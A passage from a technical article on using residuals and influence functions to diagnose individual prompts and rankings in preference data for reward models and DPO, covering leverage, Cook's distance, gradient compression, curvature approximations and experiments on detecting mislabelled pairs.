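| 1 (full explanation) | 0.857 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.571 |
| 2 (partial explanation) | 0.048 | −0.048 | 0.234 | 0.333 |
| 3 (false) | 0 | 0.952 | 0.426 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The same ambiguity exists in DPO (Rafailov et al.), where the reward differs from the log-ratio used in training by such a shift, $\beta \log Z(x)$.

The last two columns avoid it by using only differences between score gradients. *Residuals* (Therneau and Grambsch, 2000) lists four main residuals for Cox models: martingale, deviance, score and Schoenfeld. SAS's *The PHREG Procedure*, the manual for a widely used Cox regression program, defines the Schoenfeld residual as the features of the subject who had the event minus the average over the risk set. For a ranking, this is the winner's score gradient minus the weighted average at that stage. The score residual also accounts for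 the stages at which the annotator passed over each response, and equals the infinitesimal contribution in the previous section.

R Documentation's *Calculate Residuals for a ‘coxph’ Fit* describes an option that sums residuals over rows with the same identifier. If prompts are used as both strata and identifiers, the martingale residuals would sum to zero for every prompt, while the score residuals would sum to the prompt's full gradient. An analyst who used the martingale residuals by mistake might conclude that every prompt fits perfectly.

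A response with a small residual can still be important. The partial explanation has a residual of only 1/21, yet deleting it removes 0.742 from the loss, more than deleting either of the others. The annotator passed it over at stage 1, which contributes −2/7 to its residual, and picked it at stage 2, which contributes +1/3. These contributions nearly cancel, but both judgments add to the loss. This often happens with responses in the middle of a list.

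### Summaries of a whole prompt

Several summaries of the residuals are informative, unlike their sum. The simplest is the squared length of the residual vector, $\sum_m r_m^2$. It measures how strongly the ranking pulls on the scores, but ignores what the scores have in common and how uncertain the model was.

A standardised version takes the uncertainty into account. Let $C_i$ be the covariance matrix of the residuals over all the orders that the model considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Then define

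$$Q_i = r^\top C_i^{+}\, r,$$

where $C_i^+$ is a pseudo-inverse, needed because the zero sum makes $C_i$ singular. If the model's probabilities are right, $Q_i$ has an expected value of exactly K − 1, one for each direction in which the residuals can vary. For a pair to whose order the model gives probability $p$, it reduces to $(1-p)/p$. For a longer list, computing $C_i$ means averaging over the sets of responses that might remain at each stage, of which there are at most $2^K$.

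The prompt's loss $\ell_i$ is a third summary. It is half the deviance, which statisticians define as twice the gap between the log-likelihood of a perfect fit and that of the model. A perfect fit gives the annotator's ranking a probability of 1, so its log-likelihood is 0 and the deviance is $2\ell_i$. The expected loss under the model is the entropy of the model's distribution over rankings.

The fourth is self-influence, which estimates how much the prompt's own loss would rise if we removed it from training:

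$$\nabla \ell_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i = r^\top\, G H^{-1} G^\top r .$$

It combines the residuals with the score gradients and the curvature of the loss. For a pair, it equals $Q_i$ times the leverage h.

The table compares these four summaries for the sky ranking and the two earlier training pairs. The model assigns the annotator's order a probability of 2/3 in one pair and 1/3 in the other. The numbers in brackets are the expected values under the model.

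| Summary | Sky ranking | Sound pair | Mistaken pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 0.413 (0.980) | 0.222 (0.444) | 0.889 (0.444) |
| Standardised form $Q_i$ | 0.954 (2) | 0.5 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Loss | 0.965 (1.553) | 0.405 (0.637) | 1.099 (0.637) |
| Self-influence | 0.164 (0.174) | 0.022 (0.044) | 0.089 (0.044) |

Only the mistaken pair has summaries above their expected values. The sky ranking's loss and self-influence are about as high as the pair's, or higher, but it has more responses. All of its summaries are below their expected values, because the annotator chose the order that the model gave the highest probability.

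These measures all grow with the number of responses in a list. When all scores are equal, the residual's squared length is 0.5 for a pair and 6.17 for a list of nine, $Q_i$ is 1 and 8, and the loss is 0.69 and 12.8. Sorting a dataset of mixed list lengths by any of them would put the long lists at the top. Dividing by K − 1 corrects $Q_i$ on average, but it is not enough for the loss, because choosing among nine responses is harder than choosing between two. For the loss, it is better to subtract its expected value. Self-influence also tends to grow with list length, since each stage can add leverage. Its expected value is the prompt's expected leverage, so self-influence divided by expected leverage should be about 1 for an ordinary prompt. Plummer (2026), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, similarly proposes comparing influence with leverage to detect outliers.

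The summaries can also differ on which order is strangest. For the sky responses, the complete reversal has the largest loss, 3.04, compared with 2.86 for the order partial, false, full. But $Q_i$ is larger for the second order, 5.89 against 5.31. With pairs, $Q_i$ and the loss always rank outcomes the same way, but $Q_i$ gives much more weight to confident errors. If the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 1%, the loss would be 4.6 and $Q_i$ would be 99. A handful of such pairs could dominate an average of $Q_i$ over a dataset.

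Survival analysis also has deviance residuals, another measure calculated for each subject. They reduce the skew of martingale residuals, which *Cross validating extensions of kernel, sparse or regular partial least squares regression* (2018) describes as ranging from minus infinity to 1, by shrinking large negative values and stretching those near 1. The deviance residuals for the three sky answers are 0.512, 0.048 and −0.416. Their squares do not add up to the ranking's deviance. The last residual also depends on how the final pick is recorded, even though that pick is not a real choice. Recording the last response as censored instead of picked leaves its martingale residual at −10/21 but changes its deviance residual to −0.976. The plain loss therefore seems safer for ranked lists.

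### Cook's distance and the search for wrong labels

Self-influence is closely related to Cook's distance, which measures how far the parameters move when we delete an observation. For a shift $\delta$ in a model with d parameters, it is $\delta^\top H \delta / d$. The first-order shift $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ makes this the prompt's self-influence divided by d. With the Newton step and a preference pair, it becomes

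$$\frac{1}{d}\,Q_i\,\frac{h}{(1-h)^2},$$

which has the same form as in linear regression. Jones, Campbell and Liu (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models*, describe versions of Cook's distance for removing one individual, such as a student, and for removing a whole group, such as a school. Removing a prompt with all its responses corresponds to the second.

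In *TICDA*, Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) tested self-influence as a way to find wrong labels. They worked with models that read a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row without changing their parameters. To get parameters they could differentiate, they fitted a linear model to the larger model's internal representations. In the linear model, an example's self-influence is its leverage times its squared residual. They corrupted 20% of the labels in each of 38 datasets and sorted the examples by self-influence. On one of the models, a corrupted example ranked above a sound one 89% of the time, on average. When they sorted by influence on other examples instead, the figure was 86%.

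The researchers had corrupted these class labels artificially. A tired annotator's mistakes in ranking chatbot answers may be harder to find, because they are probably most common where the responses are close in quality and the residuals are moderate anyway. There is some evidence from real labels, though. Wojnowicz and colleagues inspected the most influential files in their malware dataset by hand, found that these were especially likely to be mislabelled, and identified some previously unrecognised malware.

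### Recent measures for preference prompts

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to define a measure for preference prompts directly from the residual vector. The nearest is the preference variance in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025). It is the variance of the model's predicted preference probability over pairs of responses to one prompt. The paper derives a bound on the size of the DPO gradient for prompt x,

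$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le C(x,\theta)\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3},$$

where C depends on $\beta$, the length of the responses and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. If the model considers nearly every pair of responses a toss-up, the prompt should therefore teach it little.

Unlike a residual, preference variance does not use the annotator's label. A prompt on which the model is confident and right has high variance and residuals near zero. The bound cannot apply to a single labelled pair. At the start of DPO, the model gives every pair a probability of 1/2, so the variance is zero, but the residuals are ±1/2 and the gradient is usually nonzero. The bound makes sense for an average over pairs in which either response is equally likely to win. Preference variance can help choose which prompts to annotate, but it cannot show whether an existing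 ranking is odd.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how complex a prompt is and how distinguishable its two responses are. It trains a model for one pass on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and records the gradient for each example. The variance of the gradient's size was 2.7 to 3.2 times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones, and 1.7 to 2.0 times as high at the upper end of the distinguishability measure as at the lower end. The gradient's size for a pair is the residual times the length of $g_1 - g_2$, and the experiment does not separate these two factors. So the model may have fitted the complex prompts worse or had larger score gradients on them.

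*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* instead uses a loss-based measure called LossDiff, which compares a pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a model tuned on validation data.

### A good fit can hide a large influence

Residuals are least informative about prompts with high leverage, because training fits the model closely to them. By contrast, the earlier pair where the annotator clicked the wrong button has little leverage, because many other prompts also train the model on correct steps. The model gives that pair's recorded choice a probability of only 1/3.

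Prompt B asks for an explanation of the tides. Its two responses have the same number of correct steps, but the annotator prefers the one in verse. No other prompt in the dataset has a response in verse. If verse has its own parameter $\varphi$, with a small penalty $\lambda\varphi^2/2$ to keep it finite and λ = 0.0455, training ends at $\varphi = \ln 9$, where the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9. The curvature for $\varphi$ is 0.09 from the prompt and 0.0455 from the penalty, so the prompt's leverage is 0.09/0.1355 = 0.66.

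| | Prompt A (wrong click) | Prompt B (verse) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of the chosen response | 0.667 | 0.100 |
| Loss | 1.099 | 0.105 |
| Standardised form $Q_i$ | 2 | 0.111 |
| Leverage | 0.044 | 0.664 |
| Self-influence | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| Cook's distance with Newton step, times d | 0.097 | 0.654 |
| Actual rise in own loss after retraining without it | 0.098 | 0.588 |
| Residual after retraining without it | 0.698 | 0.500 |

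For prompt A, the rest of the data about correct steps consists of pairs in the same kind of mix as before. Residual, loss and $Q_i$ all rank prompt A far above prompt B, and self-influence ranks it slightly above. But removing B raises B's loss six times as much as removing A raises A's, because the model's whole preference for verse comes from prompt B. Only the measure with the factor $1/(1-h)^2$ correctly ranks B above A. Plummer finds the same pattern in linear models, where measures based on deleting an observation grow without limit as leverage approaches 1, while those based on slightly changing its weight stay finite.

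None of these numbers measures B's effect on a particular target quantity. For example, removing B would not change the loss on the held-out pair in the earlier calculations, because that pair has no verse in it.

The same thing happens in ordinary regression. Wojnowicz and colleagues give the variance of a fitted residual as $(1-h)\sigma^2$, where $h$ is the point's leverage and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The residual of a point with a leverage of 0.9 therefore has only a tenth of the noise variance. In the extreme case, a language model with far more parameters than prompts can memorise every ranking, including the wrong ones, so that all the residuals and losses are close to zero.

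A prompt's residuals should come from a model that has not trained on that prompt. One can split the prompts into five groups, train five models that each leave out one group, and use each model to score the group it left out. This takes five training runs instead of one per prompt. All rows with the same prompt must go into the same group, and close paraphrases should too, or the model will have trained on the prompt or a near copy of it. If training makes a single pass over the data, one can instead record each prompt's residuals just before the model first updates on it, which takes less compute. Early prompts will then have larger residuals than later ones because the model is still learning, so one should compare only prompts from the same part of the run.

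Held-out residuals measure how surprising a ranking is given the rest of the data, not how much the ranking changed the model. In the table, prompt B has a held-out residual of exactly 0.5 because, without it, the model neither favors nor penalizes verse. A prompt could have this residual whether its effect on the model is very large or zero.

### What a large residual can mean

A large held-out residual may mean that the annotator made a mistake, or that the prompt is hard and the model has not learned enough to agree with a correct annotation. Wojnowicz and colleagues distinguish errors in labelling from errors in modelling, and treat an influential example that the model gets wrong as a sign of one or the other. A developer would want to remove or correct mislabelled examples, but collect more examples of the hard prompts.

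Annotators may also disagree with each other. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that using one fixed $\beta$ for all the data treats every judgment as equally confident and consistent, whatever the prompt or annotator. On a matter of taste, half of the annotators can contradict the model without any of them being wrong. Such disagreement probably causes some of the misfit in real data. In *MoPLEx* (2026), a mixture of Plackett–Luce models ranked UltraFeedback responses more accurately than a single one did. The dataset covers four criteria, so one set of scores has to be a compromise between them. When the misfit arises this way, the model's assumptions are at fault, as Nagpal argues for polarising topics.

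Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that some of this misfit remains in a model of any size. For any three responses, the score differences from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1 must sum to zero. If the corresponding log-odds of people's real preferences do not sum to zero, no scores can reproduce them. They call the mean squared deviation of this sum from zero the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

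This can happen without circular preferences. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 1 to 3. The majority's order is consistent, but the first two figures imply that 80% should prefer 1 to 3. With equal numbers of judgments on each pair, the best-fitting scores give about 61.5% for the first two comparisons and 71.8% for the third. All three are off by about five percentage points, and neither more annotators nor a larger network would change that.

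A single ranking cannot separate these explanations, but several rankings of the same responses can partly separate them. Suppose, as before, that two of three annotators prefer the response with feature 1, which matches the model's probability of 2/3. That response then has residuals of 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, which average to zero. The annotators disagree, and the model predicts the split correctly. If all three had preferred the other response, the residuals would all be −2/3. A mistake by one annotator would then be an unlikely explanation, but all three could still have misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

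Repeated rankings would also allow checks of the Plackett–Luce assumption. *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings* (2018) found few existing tools for this and proposes one that compares how often people pick each item at the first stage and at the last. This works for a survey in which hundreds of people rank the same five items. When each prompt has its own responses and a single annotator, the counts would all be 0 or 1, which is too little data for the comparison, so somebody has to read the prompt instead.

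## Estimating influence in a large language model

With one parameter, applying the inverse curvature meant dividing by 5. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curvature matrix would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, and even one score gradient takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number. Analysts therefore compress the gradients and approximate the curvature.

### From responses to estimates

1. Run the trained model on each response with its prompt, record the score $s_m$, and backpropagate from it to get the score gradient $g_m$.
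2. Compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection, or compute it only for adapter weights, and store it with the score.
3. Compute the stage probabilities from the prompt's K scores.
4. Use these probabilities to combine the K stored gradients into one gradient for removing the prompt or one of its responses.
5. Multiply the gradient of the target quantity by an approximate inverse curvature, and take the dot product of the result with each combined gradient.

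Because H is symmetric, step 5 can apply the inverse of H to the target instead of to every item, so each new target needs only one such calculation.

All the gradients in step 4 are weighted sums of the same K score gradients. For the sky prompt, the log-likelihood gradients have these weights:

| Measure | Weight on $g_1$ | Weight on $g_2$ | Weight on $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 0.429 | 0.048 | −0.476 |
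| Deleting response 1 | 0.429 | −0.286 | −0.143 |
| Deleting response 2 | 0.229 | 0.048 | −0.276 |
| Deleting response 3 | 0.095 | 0.381 | −0.476 |
| Infinitesimal, response 3 | 0.082 | 0.263 | −0.345 |

When we delete a response, the weight on that response's gradient is its residual, because the loss of the shortened list doesn't depend on the deleted response's score. Computing leverage, self-influence and the Newton correction also requires dot products between the K gradients, weighted by the inverse curvature, but no more backward passes.

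For 50,000 prompts with four responses each, the procedure takes 200,000 backward passes, roughly the computation of training on the dataset once. If each compressed gradient has 8,192 four-byte numbers, the full set takes up about 6.6 GB. The uncompressed gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 3.2 million GB. Storing one gradient per prompt would reduce the 6.6 GB to 1.6 GB, but would make it impossible to recover the influence of individual responses. It would also save little computation, since the model still has to process all four responses.

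*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that computing and storing compressed gradients for a 32-billion-parameter model takes 0.247 seconds per training example on one NVIDIA B200 chip. At that rate, 200,000 responses would take just under 14 hours.

### Compressing the gradients

A random projection compresses every gradient by multiplying it by the same random matrix, which here has 8,192 rows. The projection roughly preserves dot products, with a typical error of $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 1.1%, of the product of the two gradients' lengths. It is also linear, so combining compressed gradients gives the same result as compressing the combination.

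The matrix would have 6.6 × 10^13 entries for an 8-billion-parameter model, so practical methods give it a simpler structure. *LoRIF* (2026) describes one such method, LoGra, which treats a layer's gradient as a grid of inputs and outputs and compresses each side separately. Reducing a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to a 16-by-16 grid takes 131,072 random numbers, and 32 such layers would give 8,192 numbers per response.

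Another way to save space is to compute gradients for fewer weights. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters. The adapter gradients then cover every weight that training could change. If training changed all the weights, computing gradients for only a few layers would miss an item's effect on the rest. Min and colleagues trained adapters for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, which left 42 million numbers per gradient, or 160 MB. They shuffled these numbers, applied a random projection and summed the results in equal-sized bins, which reduced each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, or 256 KB.

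Accurate dot products don't guarantee accurate influence estimates, because the projection also changes the curvature matrix that the analyst inverts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, prove that without damping, the projection needs at least as many rows as the rank of the curvature matrix. With 50,000 rankings of four responses, that rank could be as high as 150,000. With damping $\lambda$, the requirement depends instead on the effective dimension,

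$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. This is the total leverage of the dataset after damping. In their experiments on small image models, 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough, so 8,192 numbers might be enough for an effective dimension of about 80 to 800. More damping lowers the effective dimension, but it also moves the estimate further from the undamped one. The damping that best predicted retraining was typically an intermediate value.

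Heo, Rosser and Kim save further space by storing only the sign of each compressed number, plus one scale per layer. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 KB per example than competing compression methods did with 1,536 KB. Ranked lists may be harder to compress this way, because similar responses have similar gradients, which largely cancel in the weighted sums, while the rounding errors do not. Subtracting one response's gradient from the others and rounding the differences would probably be safer. The subtraction doesn't change the weighted sums, because the weights in each row of the table sum to zero.

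### Approximating the inverse curvature

Once each gradient is projected to 8,192 numbers, the curvature matrix takes up only 268 MB. An analyst can build it from the stored gradients and stage probabilities, add damping and invert it directly. Without projection, the analyst can choose from several approximations.

Conjugate gradient and Neumann-series methods solve $(H+\lambda I)v = \nabla f$ without ever storing H. They start from a guess and improve it using products of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute. The Neumann update is

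$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\bigl[(H+\lambda I)v - \nabla f\bigr],$$

with step size $\alpha$. Its answer becomes exact with enough iterations, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that this can take thousands for each target. Conjugate gradient struggles when small batches of data supply the curvature.

Stopping the iteration early makes the estimate less accurate in directions with low curvature. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no damping, ten iterations in a direction with curvature 5 get within 0.1% of the right factor, 1/5. In a direction with curvature 0.05, they reach only 0.98, while the right factor is 20. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after $J$ iterations acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. In their tests on two image datasets, keeping only the high-curvature directions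 made the estimates worse. Rare features of preference data, such as the answer in verse, are likely to lie in low-curvature directions.

Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) uses the fact that a layer's gradient is built from its input activations $a$ and the gradients $\delta$ at its outputs. It approximates the layer's curvature by

$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top].$$

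For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, K-FAC replaces the 2.8 × 10^14 entries of the curvature matrix with 34 million. It ignores curvature between layers and treats activations and output gradients as independent. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps the same directions but re-estimates the curvature along each from actual gradients. More computation doesn't bring either method closer to the exact answer. For a ranking loss, the output gradients $\delta$ should be computed with winners sampled from the model's probabilities at each stage, not with the annotator's picks.

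Min and colleagues used DataInf, which inverts a separate damped matrix for each training pair and averages the inverses, instead of averaging the matrices and inverting the result. Each inverse has a simple formula, so the calculation needs only dot products. But the two methods can give considerably different results. With curvatures of 1 and 9 and damping of 1, the average of the inverses is 0.30, while the inverse of the average is 0.17.

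The method that needs the least compute drops the curvature and takes the dot product of the item's gradient with the target's. This assumes that the rest of the data constrains every direction in parameter space equally well. In the earlier comparison, self-influence was 0.089 for the prompt with the wrong click and 0.074 for the prompt with the verse answer. Without curvature, the values are 0.444 and 0.010, so the verse prompt looks negligible, although removing it had the larger effect.

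Better approximations seem to help. Wang and colleagues ran a few hundred Neumann iterations, sped up with EK-FAC, and compared the predictions with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. The rank correlation was around 0.5 in many settings and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged estimates over several trained models. For a convolutional image network, EK-FAC alone reached 0.25, while their averaged method reached 0.6. To get the retraining results for GPT-2, they fine-tuned 1,000 models.

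Heo, Rosser and Kim tested compressed influence estimates on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Retraining these models would have taken too much compute, so they measured how closely the estimates agreed with EK-FAC. On GPT-2, compressed estimates that agreed more closely with EK-FAC generally also predicted retraining better. Still, agreement on a 32-billion-parameter model shows only that compression preserved EK-FAC's ranking, which could itself be wrong. None of these tests used preference data.

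Some studies also rescale the estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces a model's grammar to its training sentences, uses damped EK-FAC and divides each influence by the size of the training gradient, so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. This would be a bad choice for finding wrong labels in preference pairs, because the division cancels the size of the residual, so a mislabeled pair would count no more than a correctly labeled one.

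### Early stopping and random seeds

The original derivation assumed that training reached a unique minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites work showing that, for neural networks, influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained model's parameters would change if the item's loss term were removed, with one penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving the parameters. The trained model doesn't have to be at a minimum, but the result may differ from what a new training run would produce.

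Damping is a numerical fix, but it also sets the strength of the second penalty, so it changes the quantity being estimated. Adding damping of 1 to the sky example changes the estimated shift from −0.181 to −0.151.

The result of retraining also depends on the random seed, which determines the order of the data and any random starting weights. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is a noisy but valid test of influence estimates. Suppose removing a response changes the average of the target quantity by a hundredth of that quantity's standard deviation across seeds. It would take about 80,000 runs with the response and 80,000 without it for that change to be twice its standard error.

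Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained model as a draw from a distribution of possible models. They prove that, under certain conditions, shifting each trained model by its own influence estimate approximates the distribution after training data is removed, even if the loss isn't convex. In one of their examples, the item that most changed the average prediction was not the one that most changed the distribution. Averaging influence over seeds would miss this, so it makes sense to report the spread as well. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the distributional approach to large language models without using a curvature matrix.

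### When the model saw the item

An influence function computed at the final model gives identical items identical values, whether the model saw them first or last. TracIn, which Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapt to reinforcement learning, instead adds up an item's effects at the steps that used it:

$$\text{TracIn}(i) = \sum_{t:\, i \in \text{batch } t} \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t),$$

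where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. (For a batch's average loss, each term also needs dividing by the batch size.) The gradients come from the model as it was at each step. If training on the sky prompt begins at $\theta = 0$, its log-likelihood gradient is 1.5, compared with 0.905 at the end. Similarly, Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, builds up influence from single steps and splits each into similarity, normalisation and prediction gap. The prediction gap plays the role of the residual here.

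TracIn ignores how later training changes an item's effect. Unrolled differentiation includes this by following the estimated effect of removal, $\delta_t$, through every step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\,\mathbf 1[i\in\text{batch } t],$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature of the batch's average loss and B is the batch size. The factor $I-\eta_t H_t$ makes old effects fade in directions with positive curvature. If $\eta_t H_t$ is 0.01 in some direction, only 0.7% of an effect remains after 500 further steps. If it is 0.0001, 95% remains. A wrong label near the end of a single pass may therefore matter more than the same label at the start, although a falling learning rate works against this.

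Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if a model converges to a local minimum, unrolled differentiation approaches the ordinary influence function, given long enough training and suitably shrinking steps. A component in directions with no curvature is an exception and can depend on the order of the data. The exact recursion must track each response separately, which is impractical for the 200,000 responses in the example dataset. SOURCE, which Wang and colleagues also tested, is an approximation that needs less computation. It divides training into segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. Even TracIn at five saved checkpoints would need a million backward passes for this dataset.

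### From the reward model to the policy

DPO trains the policy directly, so the estimates apply to the policy itself. With a separate reward model, as in Min and colleagues' work, the estimates apply only to the reward model, not to the language model that learns from its scores.

A pair that improves the reward model doesn't necessarily improve the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores vary little across the policy's responses. Halving every score, for example, leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the variance to a quarter. The paper also shows that a reward model that works well for one language model can work poorly for another, so a pair's influence on the policy also depends on which policy is being trained.

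In the ideal case, the policy reaches the closed-form optimum from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Differentiating its logarithm shows how a small change in reward, $\Delta r$, changes the policy:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y\mid x) \approx \frac1\beta\Bigl(\Delta r(x,y) - \mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi}\,[\Delta r(x,y')]\Bigr).$$

Only the change in a response's reward relative to the policy's average change matters. Suppose the policy can give only the three sky answers, the reference model finds them equally likely, and β = 1. Removing the sky prompt from the reward data lowers their rewards by 0.362, 0.181 and 0, and the probability of the full explanation falls from 0.571 to about 0.512. For a real model, an analyst could estimate the average by sampling responses from the policy, then use the right-hand side as the target quantity. This requires no new gradients for the training data.

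Real policies don't reach this optimum exactly. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) treats preference-based reinforcement learning as two nested problems, with the reward parameters $\phi$ outside and the trained policy parameters $\theta$ inside. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's objective and training maximises it, a shift $\Delta\phi$ in the reward model moves the policy by

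$$\Delta\theta \approx -\bigl[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\bigr]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J\;\Delta\phi .$$

Tracing a preference's influence through the reward model to the policy requires a second inverse curvature matrix, for the policy, and again assumes that training converged. In PPO, each update also changes which responses the policy generates next. *A Snapshot of Influence* notes that this sampling prevents direct differentiation and that errors from ignoring it may compound exponentially over rounds. It therefore measures influence within a single round, but only the influence of generated responses, not of the preferences used to train the reward model.

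In iterative training, developers also retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the change in the reward model caused by a change in the policy is an average of influence functions, weighted by how the policy change affects each response's probability. They used a TracIn approximation to avoid computing the inverse curvature when training Llama-3.2-1B. Online methods that train the policy directly have a similar complication. Wu and colleagues show that when the policy generates the lists of responses it learns from, the gradient has an extra term, equal to each list's loss times the gradient of its responses' log-probabilities. An influence estimate for a fixed dataset omits this term.

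A direct test would remove a group of prompts, retrain the reward model, train a new policy against it, and repeat both stages with several seeds.

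## What experiments on preference data have found

Most experiments on preference data remove or select pairs. A result for a pair also holds for its prompt and for either response when each prompt has exactly one pair, but when a prompt has several, removing one leaves the others in place. Some of the studies below remove whole sources of data or replace one response with another, but none deletes a single response from a ranking of three or more.

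### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can be used to find labels from biased annotators. They took 15,000 pairs from a dataset of conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. In one version they swapped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won, and in another they swapped 4.17% so that the more flattering response won. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and computed each pair's influence on the loss for validation pairs without that bias.

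Influence scores ranked a swapped pair as more harmful than an unswapped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery. Other scores, such as the reward model's uncertainty about a pair, were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Influence scores also detected more of the swapped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for flattery.

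Swapped labels are rare, however, so a detector this accurate would still flag mostly unswapped pairs. If the influence values of swapped and unswapped pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching 80% of the 984 labels swapped for length would also flag about 5,100 of the other 14,016 pairs.

The survey of real labels mentioned earlier had a better hit rate because it covered only the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence. Annotators found 47 of these mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random 100. Swapping all 100 flagged labels would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38, so influence seems more useful for choosing which labels people should review than for correcting them automatically. In the experiments with artificial bias, accuracy on the validation pairs rose after the researchers swapped the most harmful labels and retrained.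 But they had used the same validation pairs to choose which labels to swap, so the gain may not carry over to other data.

A validation set of 50 pairs was enough to detect the bias. The detection rate fell to 62% when the validation pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, so their similarity to the training data seems to matter more than their number.

Min and colleagues also used influence to correct how an annotator weighted the qualities of a response. A simulated expert, Alice, labelled 432 pairs, and a simulated non-expert, Bob, labelled 8,218. Each judged responses by a weighted sum of human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob's weights were wrong. They computed the influence of Bob's pairs on the loss for Alice's, then fitted a classifier that separated his helpful pairs from his harmful ones by their ratings, and used it to adjust his weights.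 Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. Two methods that compared pairs by distance instead of influence made both figures worse. The simulation gave both annotators the same ratings, whereas a real novice might also misjudge how correct a response is.

### Deleting the worst pairs

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* tested whether finding and deleting harmful pairs improves a reward model, using adapters on Llama-3.2-1B and the roughly 8,500 pairs of short summaries described earlier. The researchers ranked the pairs by their average influence on 100 validation pairs, deleted the worst, and retrained from the original checkpoint. Deleting 10% raised test accuracy by 1.5% compared with using all the data.

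The researchers say this gain is not statistically significant. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure is already about 1.5 percentage points. To save computation, they also discarded the summarized posts. Without the post, a reward model cannot tell whether a summary is accurate, so a pair in which the annotator preferred a dull but accurate summary may have looked like noise.

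The researchers also tried gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature. It did about as well as random deletion at finding harmful pairs, and worse than influence. Yet both methods ranked largely the same pairs as worst. If the researchers deleted mostly the same pairs with each method, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

Influence and gradient similarity produced very different rankings of the most helpful pairs, and gradient similarity identified these pairs better. Deleting the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model to chance accuracy, while deleting the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. The researchers suggest that curvature matters mainly around harmful pairs. Poor curvature estimates could also explain the result, since the researchers used conjugate gradient with a fresh batch of only 20 pairs at each iteration, and that method is known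 to work poorly with small batches.

### Why middling values can beat the highest

One could also keep only the best pairs instead of deleting the worst. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* reports that the pairs with the highest influence are not the best to keep. The researchers ran DPO on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They measured each pair's influence as the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of 3,000 validation pairs. A high value means removing the pair should raise validation loss. They split the pairs into three equal groups, continued training on each group separately, and tracked 300 test pairs.

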